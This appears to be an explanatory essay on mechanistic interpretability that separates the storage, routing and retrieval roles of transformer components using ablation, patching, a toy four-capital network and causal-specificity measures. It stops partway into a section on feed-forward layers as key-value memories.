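# Routing, retrieval and storage: three causal roles of components in a neural network

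## Transformer components, ablation and the inference from damage to storage

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. After the words "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives the highest probability to "Paris", which those words do not mention. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find the parts that produce such an answer. A part may hold the link between France and Paris in its weights (storage), only select information and move it from one place to another (routing), or help bring the stored link to the output in response to the prompt (retrieval). Damaging any of these parts can change the answer, so researchers cannot infer a part's role from a changed answer alone.

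Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the transformer suits this kind of analysis partly because it is modular, with each component adding its own contribution to a shared running total.

### One prompt through a transformer

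The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. We assume that "The capital of France is" makes five tokens, one per word. The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and the row for "France" is the same in every sentence. Many models also add a vector that encodes the token's position.

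These five vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The two models in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied factual recall have 48 layers (GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters) and 28 layers (GPT-J, with 6 billion). A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds to it. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one layer's update as:

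new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Because each layer applies the rule, the final vector equals the embedding plus everything the components have added. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) An experimenter can therefore remove one component's contribution without removing the others, although components in later layers will then compute from a different input.

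Several attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At the last position, "is", the head compares the query with the key at every position up to and including "is", while a mask hides later positions. Each comparison yields a score, q·k/√d, where q is the query, k is the key and d is the number of entries in each. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at "is".

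Suppose a head at "is" puts an attention weight of 0.9 on "France". Its output is then mostly a transformed copy of what the residual stream at "France" contained at the start of that layer. The query and key matrices determine which position the head copies from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies and in what form.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. The model needs them to complete the example prompt because it predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, and the embedding of "is", the token at that position, contains nothing about France.

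The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the vector at that position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants. W₁ expands h into a much longer list of intermediate values, one for each "neuron". The function σ is nonlinear; in the original transformer it sets negative values to zero. W₂ maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. At "France", the feed-forward layer can use the vector there to compute what it adds to that vector, but it has no access to the other four positions.

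After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by an unembedding matrix. This produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2 and GPT-J). Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest logit, it is the model's most probable continuation.

Later models differ in the details. In Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks and runs only a few of them for a given token. Both models still have an additive residual stream, so the experiments that depend on it still apply.

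### Where "Paris" comes from

Parameters are the weights that training sets: the embedding matrix, the matrices inside each head and feed-forward layer, and the unembedding matrix. They are the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the model computes from those weights for one particular input, such as the residual stream at "France" after layer 12, or the output of one head at "is".

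The output probabilities depend only on the tokens in the prompt and the parameters. Given the prompt "Paris is the capital of France. The capital of France is", the model could get the answer by copying a word from the text. The shorter prompt, "The capital of France is", does not contain the answer. A network of the same shape with random weights would be no more likely to favor "Paris" than any other token after this prompt. The link between France and Paris must therefore come from the trained parameters.

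That argument is sound, but it shows only that the fact is somewhere in the weights. Geva and colleagues list three possible sources for information about a subject that the prompt does not state: the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the parameters of the attention heads, and the parameters of the feed-forward layers. All three are parameters, so the argument does not distinguish between them.

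Finding "Paris" in the activations does not show where the fact is stored either. At some layer, the residual stream at "is" must come to contain information that favours "Paris", or the unembedding matrix could not give that token a high score. But that information lasts only for one run, and the weights that put it there may be many layers earlier and may have acted at another position.

In the usual division of labour, as Barez and colleagues summarise it, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve facts. This division is a generalisation from experiments and is not enforced by the architecture, since an attention head's value and output matrices are also trained weights and could in principle encode an association.

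### Ablation, activation patching and attention knockout

Researchers learn what a component contributes by intervening on it while the model runs, and ablation is the simplest such intervention. The experimenter replaces the component's output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and compares the result with the intact model's. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define a component's importance as the gap in performance between the intact and ablated models.

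The common variants differ in the replacement value. Take a head that copies from "France" to "is":

- Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. Zero is an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, because there is no reason to expect that it is a neutral value for the component.
- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over some set of reference prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a head's output as that average plus a deviation specific to the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts; mean ablation removes only the deviation.
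- Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on another prompt. If that prompt happens to be about Japan, the head delivers information about Japan.

A replacement value can also add misleading information to the input of later layers, rather than only removing information. This is one of several limits on what ablation can show.

Some experiments damage weights instead of activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), for example, sets chosen weights to zero or to an average. The two methods can be equivalent, even though damaging weights looks closer to a test of storage. Setting a head's whole output matrix to zero has exactly the same effect on the model as setting the head's output to zero.

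Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set it out as a procedure, which for the example goes like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is".
2. Run the France prompt and save its activations.
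3. Run the Italy prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one, for instance the residual stream at the country's position after layer 10.
4. See how far the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

The baseline is an ordinary run of the Italy prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a version of the technique for non-experts, uses the same three runs, with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum as subjects.

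The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Both prompts above are in English and ask for a capital, so the patch picks up components that respond to the difference between France and Italy, but cannot single out those that deal only with English or only with capitals. Pairing the France prompt with "The currency of France is" would let researchers study how the model represents the requested relation.

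The direction of copying also determines what the experiment tests. Denoising copies an activation from the run with the desired answer into the other run, to test whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. Noising copies in the opposite direction, to test whether the original activation was necessary. Noising a single component is the same as resample ablation. Both methods copy activations between runs that have identical parameters.

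Attention knockout blocks attention from one position to another. Geva and colleagues add minus infinity to the attention score between the two positions before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They do this for every head in a layer and across a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), because if they blocked only one layer, the next could carry the same information. In the example, the experimenter would stop "is" from attending to "France" and measure how far the probability of "Paris" falls. The vector at "France" stays intact at every layer, but the last position gets nothing directly from it within the window. Geva and colleagues describe the method as testing where critical information propagates rather than where it is located.

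### The step from "matters" to "contains"

A common line of reasoning runs from such experiments to a claim about storage. For some component C:

1. Disabling C changes the model's answer.
2. So C matters for the answer.
3. So C contains the knowledge.

The step in question is from "C matters" to "C contains the knowledge". The step before it is fairly safe, provided the replacement value did not itself cause the change.

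A component can be necessary for an answer without storing the fact behind it. If the unembedding matrix is set to zero, for example, every token gets the same score, so the model can no longer name the capital of France or answer any other question. This does not show that the matrix contains every fact, because the experiment removed the model's means of expressing an answer. Likewise, knocking out the attention from "is" to "France" can prevent the model from answering correctly because the last position no longer receives the information about which country the prompt names. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Weight Patching* that a module can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier modules, even when its own parameters are not the main place where the capability resides.

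Researchers do make the disputed inference from damage to storage in print, usually with a hedge. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) splits the weights of a small GPT-2 into thin slices and looks for those that matter when the model names the sport of Kobe Bryant or of Woods. Suppressing a few slices in the first feed-forward layer sharply lowers the probability of the right sport, but only for the athlete concerned. The paper takes this isolation as a sign that it may have found where the network "stored" the fact (quotation marks in the original). The isolation rules out a slice that every answer needs, but not one that merely helps the model recognise the name Kobe Bryant. Suppressing such a slice would also spoil the answer about Bryant and leave the one about Woods intact.

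*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses bolder wording. Its experiment switches off selected experts, the alternative feed-forward blocks mentioned above. GLM-4.5-Air could then no longer answer 69 of 381 questions correctly in any language, and the paper describes this as fully disabling the model's knowledge. Because the model failed in every language, the ablation probably did not disrupt only the wording of an answer in one of them. But the count would be the same whether the experts hold the fact or lie on a path that all the languages share.

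In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that zeroing as few as five attention heads reduced performance on a target task, such as mathematics, by up to 60%, with little harm to unrelated tasks. They call the heads "necessary, but not sufficient" because a model that kept these heads and lost most of the others did poorly. They describe the heads as executing a capability, not as storing facts.

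The difference between storing a fact and carrying it matters to anyone who wants to correct, delete or audit that fact. Knowledge editing, which corrects a fact by changing weights, commonly begins with an experiment to choose which feed-forward layers to modify. If those layers only carry the fact, the edit may change what passes through them and leave the old association in place elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model, may suppress a behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. Hazardous instructions or a person's private details could then resurface by another route or after further training. A model that has stopped giving an answer may still store it. To establish that it does not, an auditor has to know which parameters stored it originally.

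## Storage, routing and retrieval defined, with a worked lookup example

An auditor can learn more by substituting something specific than by only removing something. Storage, routing and retrieval each have a substitution that reveals them.

Storage is the role of parameters that encode an association, so that the right change to them changes which content the network returns. To test for storage, an experimenter rewrites those parameters and leaves the rest of the network alone. If a component stores the link between France and Paris, some change to its weights will make the network answer "Lima" when asked for the capital of France, and a different change will make it answer "Tokyo". The experimenter must be able to choose the new answer, not just remove "Paris".

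Routing means selecting which information goes where and carrying it there. A routing component delivers whatever enters it, so an experimenter can test for routing by changing the component's input or blocking its path. If "Tokyo" goes in, "Tokyo" comes out, and if the path is blocked, nothing arrives. Swapping in the matching component from a network that has learned different facts should leave the answers unchanged.

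Retrieval uses a query to bring stored content into the activations and on to the output. It consists of addressing and readout. Addressing turns the query into a signal that picks out one stored item. An experimenter can reveal addressing by keeping all weights fixed, running the question about France, and substituting the address signal from a question about Japan. The network should then return "Tokyo", which is stored correctly but answers a different question. Readout turns the retrieved content into a form that determines the output. When only readout is faulty, the content is still in the activations, but the output no longer depends on it. Setting the unembedding matrix to zero is an extreme case.

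Addressing and routing are easy to confuse because both involve selection. Addressing selects among items stored in the parameters, while routing selects among vectors the model has already computed for the current prompt, as an attention head does when it copies from "France" rather than "capital". These are roles rather than types of component, so one matrix can have two of them.

### The memory chip as an analogy

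In computer memory, separate hardware performs each role. A common type of memory chip holds data in a grid of cells, and the electric charge in each cell stands for a 0 or a 1. To read from the chip, the processor sends a binary address. The address decoder has one output wire for each row and switches on exactly one wire, so a ten-bit address selects one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. Each cell in that row then puts a very weak signal on its column wire. Sense amplifiers turn these signals into clear 0s and 1s, and a set of shared wires called a data bus carries the result to the processor.

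The memory cells correspond to storage, the decoder to addressing, the read amplifier to readout and the bus to routing. A fault in any of them gives the processor wrong data or none. A technician who cut the bus and could no longer read a file would know from the circuit diagram that the file was not stored in the bus. Researchers who study a neural network know its architecture, but that doesn't show which weights do which of these jobs.

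A network also differs from a chip in that its addresses are approximate. A chip's decoder switches one row fully on and leaves the others off, whereas a network's query usually matches many stored items to some degree and retrieves a weighted mixture of them. If the address signal puts 0.7 on the row for France and 0.1 on each of three others, the network retrieves mostly "Paris" with traces of three other capitals, and the readout can still pick "Paris". But a slightly different wording of the question may produce different weights, so a network can return an item for one phrasing and miss it for another.

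A network stores items in overlapping sets of weights, whereas a memory chip gives each item its own cells. Suppose one matrix should return the vector v₁ for the key k₁ and v₂ for the key k₂, where a key is the vector used to look up an item. The simplest such matrix is the sum v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ. If both keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3, multiplying the matrix by k₁ gives v₁ + 0.3v₂, so the result includes part of the second item. A typical entry of the matrix is a sum of contributions from both items. Setting that entry to zero damages both, and no set of entries stores only one of the items.

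A network's decoder is learned, and of its differences from a memory chip, this one causes the most trouble for claims about storage. Chip designers fix the decoder before anyone writes data to the chip, so everyone who uses the chip can rely on the same address map. Training adjusts a network's decoder and its contents together, and leaves no record of which address goes with which item.

### A network that knows four capitals

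The following network is an invented illustration, small enough to check by hand. It answers one kind of question, "What is the capital of this country?", for four countries. It has three parts:

- A selector S sends each country to one row of a table: France to row 1, Japan to row 2, Kenya to row 3 and Peru to row 4.
- A table T holds one capital in each row: Paris, Tokyo, Nairobi and Lima, in that order.
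- A bus B carries the contents of the selected row to the output.

In matrix form, the output is y = BTSx. The input x is a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the country being asked about and 0 for the others. S turns it into a list of the same kind with a 1 for the selected row, T turns that into a list with a 1 for the capital, and B passes the result on unchanged. A fixed readout picks the capital with the highest value in y, choosing at random if there is a tie. The intact network answers all four questions correctly.

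Suppose an experimenter mean-ablates one part at a time, replacing its output with its average over the four questions. Ablating the selector gives every row a weight of 0.25, so the table returns an equal mixture of the four capitals. The bus delivers that mixture to the readout, and accuracy is at chance, 25% on average. Ablating the table or the bus sends the readout the same mixture, because it is the average output of both parts.

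All three ablations therefore leave 25% accuracy. A more sensitive score would not distinguish them, because the output y is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) in each case, so the probability of the right answer and anything else computed from y are also the same. Zero ablation gives four zeros each time, which is again a tie. An experimenter who sees only the ablation results cannot tell which part holds the capitals.

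A weight transplant does distinguish them, at least in the simplest case. Suppose a donor network has the same selector and bus, but each capital is one row higher in its table, so that row 1 holds Tokyo, row 2 Nairobi, row 3 Lima and row 4 Paris. The donor answers "Tokyo" for France, "Nairobi" for Japan, "Lima" for Kenya and "Paris" for Peru. If the experimenter copies the donor's table into the original network, it gives the same four answers as the donor, and its accuracy falls to 0%, which is worse than guessing. Copying the donor's bus or selector instead changes nothing, because these work the same way in both networks.

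The answers follow the table, which suggests that the table stores them, but this result depends on the two selectors agreeing.

### The same change made through the selector

Suppose the experimenter keeps the original table of capitals but rewires the selector, so that France goes to row 2, Japan to row 3, Kenya to row 4 and Peru to row 1. The network now answers "Tokyo", "Nairobi", "Lima" and "Paris", as it did after the table transplant.

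The selector can send each of the four countries to any of the four rows, so it has 4⁴ = 256 possible wirings. Because each row holds a different capital, each wiring gives a different set of answers, and together they cover every way to assign one of the four capitals to each country. Changing the selector alone can therefore produce any mapping that rewriting the table could produce with these capitals, including one that gives Lima for every country.

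The selector would count as storage under the current definition, because an experimenter can change its parameters to make the question about France return either "Lima" or "Tokyo".

A second donor gives the same wrong answers as the first, but it has the original table and the rewired selector. Transplanting its table changes nothing, while transplanting its selector makes all four answers match the donor's. Because the two donors answer every question alike, their answers can't show in advance which transplant will have an effect.

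Transplants can also mislead when both networks answer correctly beforehand. A third donor might name all four capitals correctly but store them in a different order, with Lima in row 1 and a selector that sends Peru there. Putting its table into the original network, without its selector, makes the original network answer "Lima" for France. An observer might conclude that the donor had stored a false fact about France, when the two tables differ only in row order.

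The algebra behind this is short. Let P be any reordering of the four rows and P⁻¹ the reordering that undoes it. Then

TS = (TP⁻¹)(PS)

so a network with the table TP⁻¹ and the selector PS gives the same answers as the original. Four rows have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings, so there are 24 pairs of table and selector that no question can tell apart. In a network with continuous weights, P can be any invertible matrix, and there are infinitely many such pairs as long as nothing nonlinear stands between the two parts.

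On its own, the table is a list of four cities. It contains "Paris" but nothing about France, so the two are associated only when a selector sends France to the row containing "Paris". The claim that row 1 stores the capital of France therefore assumes an addressing convention, which is a fixed rule about which query goes to which row. Given that convention, the claim is true, and the table transplant tests it. Without one, the same behaviour supports both the claim that the table stores the association and the claim that the selector does.

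The selector can redirect a query to any item in the table, but it cannot supply an item that isn't there. To make this network answer "Canberra", someone would have to write "Canberra" into the table. This is some reason to treat the table as the store, but it applies only to new content. It doesn't settle where the link between France and Paris is stored when the network already contains both.

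### A second table that uses the same selector

The ambiguity shrinks if the network can answer more than one kind of question. For example, it could have a second table for currencies, with the euro in row 1, the yen in row 2, the shilling in row 3 and the sol in row 4. Both tables use the same selector, and the question determines which table the network reads. France still goes to row 1, which holds "Paris" in one table and "euro" in the other.

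If the experimenter writes "Lima" into row 1 of the capital table, the network gives "Lima" as the capital of France but still gives the euro as its currency. Only one of the eight answers changes. If the experimenter then restores the table and rewires the selector so that France goes to row 4, both answers about France change to the answers for Peru, "Lima" and the sol.

Rewiring the shared selector can produce far fewer sets of answers than rewriting the tables. With four countries and two relations, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to fill in the eight answers, and rewriting both tables can produce all of them. The selector has only 256 wirings, and each pairs a capital with the currency of the same country, so no wiring can make the network answer "Lima" and "euro" for France. Adding a third relation would raise the total to 4¹² = 16,777,216 but leave the selector with 256 wirings.

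Further changes to the currency table can't make the selector account work either. For France to return "Lima" and "euro" while Peru still returns "Lima" and "sol", the two countries need separate rows, because their currencies differ. Both rows must then hold "Lima" in the capital table, which requires editing that table.

The side effects of changing some of a network's weights give evidence about the role those weights play. If the change alters the network's answer about France's capital but not its other answers about France, it behaves like an edit to stored content. If every answer about France becomes the corresponding fact about Peru, the change behaves like an edit to the address. What counts as stored still depends on the addressing convention, but because many relations use the same address, a researcher has a reason to hold that address fixed and attribute the individual facts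 to what it picks out.

This reasoning has two limits. First, it doesn't rule out any of the 24 orderings, since an experimenter could reorder both tables and the selector together without changing any answer. Reuse can therefore support the claim that the tables hold the facts, but not the claim that a fact belongs to row 1 in any absolute sense. Second, it requires both tables to share an address. If a network had one selector for capitals and another for currencies, rewiring the first would change only capitals, so its side effects would look just like those of a table edit. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a real model reuses its addresses in this way.

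### Causal specificity

Philosophers of biology have worked on a similar problem. A cell needs DNA to make a protein, but it also needs enzymes and many other molecules, and removing any of them can stop production. Biologists still single out DNA as the molecule that carries the information. Critics ask what justifies this, since the other factors are causes too. One answer appeals to causal specificity, a concept developed by C. Kenneth Waters and James Woodward. *Causal selection in context* (2025) gives the reasoning behind such answers: causal relationships in general vary in specificity, so scientists who favour specific causes are not choosing them arbitrarily.

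A specific cause gives fine-grained control over its effect. In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber compares a light dimmer with a toggle switch, which controls brightness much less finely. Under Woodward's definition, which Weber quotes, cause and effect must each have a number of possible states. Many states of the cause must each lead to one particular state of the effect, not too many of them may lead to the same one, and most states of the effect must be reachable by setting the cause.

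Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this idea into a quantity. They measure the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting state of the effect:

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

H(E) is the entropy of the effect, or the uncertainty about which state it will be in. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and two tosses have two bits. H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty that remains after someone sets the cause to a known value. The hat on C means that the value was set by intervention rather than observed. The distinction matters because two things can vary together without either affecting the other. In a collection of trained networks, for example, the bus weights might correlate with the answers only because both depend on the training data. Setting the bus weights by hand removes that correlation.

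For the toy network, we take the effect to be the list of four answers about capitals and assume that every state of a component is equally probable. The table has four rows, and each can hold any of the four capitals (repeats allowed), so the table has 4⁴ = 256 possible states. Each state gives a different list of answers. The uncertainty about the list is log₂ 256 = 8 bits before we set the table and zero afterwards, so the table's specificity is 8 bits.

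A bus that is either intact or cut has two states, so setting it can remove at most 1 bit of uncertainty. It removes exactly 1 bit if a cut bus produces no answer. If the network guesses when the bus is cut, it removes about 0.98 bits, because the guesses will occasionally match the right answers.

The selector has 256 possible wirings, and each gives a different list of answers. Its specificity is 8 bits, the same as the table's.

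| Part | Accuracy after ablation | Effect of transplant from the first donor | Possible states | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selector | 25% | none | 256 wirings | 8 bits |
| Table | 25% | all four answers follow the donor | 256 sets of contents | 8 bits |
| Bus | 25% | none | intact or cut | at most 1 bit |

The measure does better than ablation because it separates the bus from the table, but it does not separate the selector from the table. We would expect this from the count of 256 mappings, since with only one relation, the selector and the table give an experimenter equally fine control over the answers.

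### Objections to the measure

Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that mutual information captures only part of what people mean by specificity. It measures a cause's range of influence, but not how close the relation is to one cause for each effect. In his example, one strain of bacteria has four versions of a gene, two that make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic and two that do not. A second strain has one version of each kind. By this measure, the gene's specificity is 1 bit in both strains, but switching versions always changes resistance in the second strain and does so in only two cases out of three in the first.

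Bourrat proposes a second measure for this, the variation of information, H(E | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | E). It is zero when the states of the cause and the effect correspond one to one. He finds 1 bit for the first strain and zero for the second.

The toy network would show the same effect if Italy replaced Peru. France and Italy both use the euro, so sending France to Italy's row would not change the answer about its currency. The selector's specificity for currencies would fall from 8 bits to 6, and its variation of information would rise from zero to 2 bits. With four different capitals, however, variation of information is zero for the table, the selector, and a bus that produces no answer when cut. The measure corrects a real omission, but it can't distinguish these three parts.

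Another dispute concerns the difference between permissive causes, which allow a process to go ahead, and instructive causes, which determine what it produces. A bus that is either intact or cut looks permissive, and a table looks instructive. Woodward suggested that instructive causes are simply the more specific ones. Calcott argues that this misses key features of permissive causes, and uses a separate measure of how switch-like they are. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott’s permissive and instructive cause distinction*, replies that Calcott misreads Woodward's notion of specificity and that one of Calcott's new measures partly duplicates what that notion already covered.

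The most serious difficulty in applying the measure to a network is that the result depends on which states the experimenter allows and how probable each one is. Griffiths and colleagues say that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. The bus scored 1 bit because the calculation allowed it only two states. If the experimenter may connect each of the bus's four incoming wires to any outgoing one, the bus has 256 states and a specificity of 8 bits, and the measure no longer distinguishes it from the table.

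Probabilities can have the same effect. Bourrat recounts a model by Griffiths and colleagues in which a cell copies one of four equally probable DNA sequences into RNA, using an enzyme that works half the time. The DNA and the enzyme each score 1 bit. The toy network gives the same values if it has a single row with four possible contents and a bus that is cut half the time. With eight possible contents, the row would rise to 1.5 bits and the bus would stay at 1.

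One way to avoid arbitrary choices is to count only the variation that occurs. Griffiths and colleagues did this for a fruit fly gene called DSCAM, in a study Weber discusses. Cells can splice (cut and rejoin) the RNA copy of this gene into 38,016 different versions from the same DNA. Splicing varies across the neurons of one fly's brain while the DNA stays the same, so splicing scores 15.2 bits and DNA scores zero.

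A trained network is like the fly in this respect. Its weights are the same for every prompt, so the actual variation in its table is zero, and so is the table's specificity. The address signal is an activation, so it varies from one prompt to the next. With four equally frequent countries, it carries 2 bits of information about the answer. The signal that selects a fact therefore scores higher on this measure than the weights that store it, which is the reverse of what a researcher looking for storage would want.

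Weber proposes counting only relevant variation, meaning states that "biologically normal" interventions could bring about. Natural processes must be able to produce such an intervention with non-negligible probability, and it must be compatible with the normal functioning of the rest of the organism. Single-letter mutations in DNA qualify. For a protein of 333 amino acids, he calculates that changing just two of them gives DNA about 24.4 bits, more than splicing achieves in DSCAM.

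Weber applies the same criterion to the molecules that read the genetic code, which are the closest parallel to the selector. Certain small RNA molecules, together with the enzymes that load them, determine which amino acid goes with each three-letter group in the sequence. Someone who could reassign them at every step could make the cell build any protein from the same DNA, just as someone who rewires the selector can get any list of capitals from the same table. Weber accepts that these molecules have as much potential specificity as DNA, but says biologists still regard them as machinery for reading the information in DNA, because no normal process changes the code at every step.

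Weber's criterion depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* points out that how much fine-grained influence a cause has depends on which types of influence biologists recognise as relevant. There is no established list of these types for neural networks. Training is the obvious candidate for a normal process, but it changes selectors as well as tables, so the first half of the criterion does not exclude a rewired selector. The second half can exclude it in the network with two tables, where sending France to Peru's row to change its capital also gives it the wrong currency, while a table edit leaves the currency alone. With only one table, rewiring the selector disturbs no other answer, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer the table.

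## Storage: how weights encode an association

### The outer-product memory

The two-item matrix v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ from the comparison with a memory chip extends to any number of items as W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. Multiplying W by a query q gives Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q), a sum of all the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query.

Take two items with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and values v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). The matrix W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the query k₁ returns (1, 0.6). We decode this result by taking its dot product with each value. The correct value, v₁, scores 1 and v₂ scores 0.6, so the memory retrieves the correct value by a margin of 0.4. The 0.6 is cross-talk, an unwanted contribution from the other item, and it equals k₁·k₂, the overlap between the two keys.

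Perpendicular keys would produce no cross-talk, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular vectors, though it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. In 1,024 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.03, positive or negative. If we store 10,000 random pairs in a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, cross-talk gives a typical wrong answer a score of about 0.1, positive or negative, and the highest of the 9,999 wrong answers a score of about 0.4. The right answer scores about 1, so it still has the highest score even though the matrix stores almost ten times as many pairs as it has dimensions.

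A different choice of weights can also remove cross-talk. The matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns exactly v₁ for k₁ and exactly v₂ for k₂. It encodes the same two associations as W, although three of its four entries differ.

For each training example, gradient descent changes a linear layer's weights by an outer product of an error signal and the layer's input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to express any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value memory of its training examples. This result also covers the query matrix of an attention head, so having this form doesn't show that a layer's role is storage.

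### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that the feed-forward layers of a transformer work in much the same way. They take the usual feed-forward formula, leave out its constants, and call the two matrices K, for keys, and V, for values:

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector at one token position. Read as a lookup, the calculation has three steps:

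1. It takes the dot product of x with each row kᵢ of the first matrix, K. A high result means that x matches the pattern kᵢ responds to.
2. The nonlinear function f sets negative results to zero. What remains is a coefficient mᵢ for each neuron.
3. It multiplies each row vᵢ of the second matrix, V, by mᵢ and adds up the products.

Without the activation function f, the layer would be exactly an outer-product memory. If only the second and third neurons respond, with coefficients 2 and 0.5, the layer adds 2v₂ + 0.5v₃ to the residual stream.

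In the toy network's terms, the first matrix and the nonlinearity f are the selector, and the second matrix is the table that holds the content, so one feed-forward layer contains both. The nonlinearity removes some of the ambiguity between them, because an invertible matrix can transfer part of the computation from one to the other only if it reorders the neurons or rescales them by positive factors.

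Geva and colleagues tested their interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled 160 keys and found the 25 training passages that produced the highest coefficients for each. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 passages, and found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Keys in lower layers mostly matched wording, while keys in higher layers mostly matched topics. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

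For the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each vᵢ by the model's output matrix to find which next token it made most likely. They compared this token with the one that actually followed the passage that best matched the key. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, and agreed in up to 3.5% of cases in higher layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so 3.5% is a real effect, but the tokens still differed for most key-value pairs. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may represent tokens in a different form from the output matrix, which would make the test unsuitable there.

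They also found that a single key-value pair rarely determines a layer's top-ranked token. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every individual value vector.

This evidence made the key-value interpretation plausible, but it is all correlational, since nobody changed a value vector to see whether the answer changed. The patterns were also of the kind "ends with a time range", which is very different from a factual association such as the link between France and Paris.

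*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats feed-forward layers as key-value memories. It compares them with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into recognisable features, and finds them nearly as interpretable. This is encouraging for people who want to understand feed-forward layers, but it's weak evidence that the layers store associations, since a neuron that recognised French place names without storing anything about them would also be easy to interpret.

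### Parameter specialization

If value vectors hold facts, each one could hold facts about a few subjects or many. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this in 20 open models in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, using ten questions about each of 525 Wikipedia subjects.

For each subject, they recorded every neuron's average coefficient on the ten questions and on 50 questions about other subjects. They ranked the neurons by the difference and set the coefficients of the top group to zero in every layer after the fifth. After this ablation, they subtracted the model's accuracy on the subject from its accuracy on unrelated questions, then divided by its original accuracy to get a specialization score. If a model starts at 80% and falls to 60% on unrelated questions and 30% on the subject, it scores (60 − 30)/80 = 0.375. They averaged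 the score over groups of 10% to 50% of the neurons.

Models that answered more of the questions correctly had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.92. Newer models also tended to score higher. Hong and colleagues conclude that stronger models concentrate related knowledge in fewer vectors. They also trained two models further and report that putting similar knowledge into the same vectors improved performance.

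Part of the correlation may come from how the score is calculated. The questions had four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. If ablation doesn't push accuracy below 25% or raise it on unrelated questions, a model with 35% accuracy before ablation can score at most (35 − 25)/35 ≈ 0.29, while one with 80% can reach 0.69. Stronger models could therefore score higher without being more specialized. But Hong and colleagues saw a similar trend when the models wrote free answers, where guesses are almost never right, so the scoring can't fully explain the correlation.

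The method also has the same weakness as the Kobe Bryant experiment, since neurons that only recognise a mention of Harry Potter would produce the same score as neurons that hold facts about him. The results show only that, in stronger models, the neurons needed for one subject differ more from those needed for others.

### Training feed-forward layers apart from attention

In an ordinary transformer, the input to a feed-forward layer is a mixture of everything that earlier layers have added, which makes it hard to say what the query was. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, avoided this problem by changing the architecture. Their update rule is

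new vector = old vector + attention output + FF(original token embedding)

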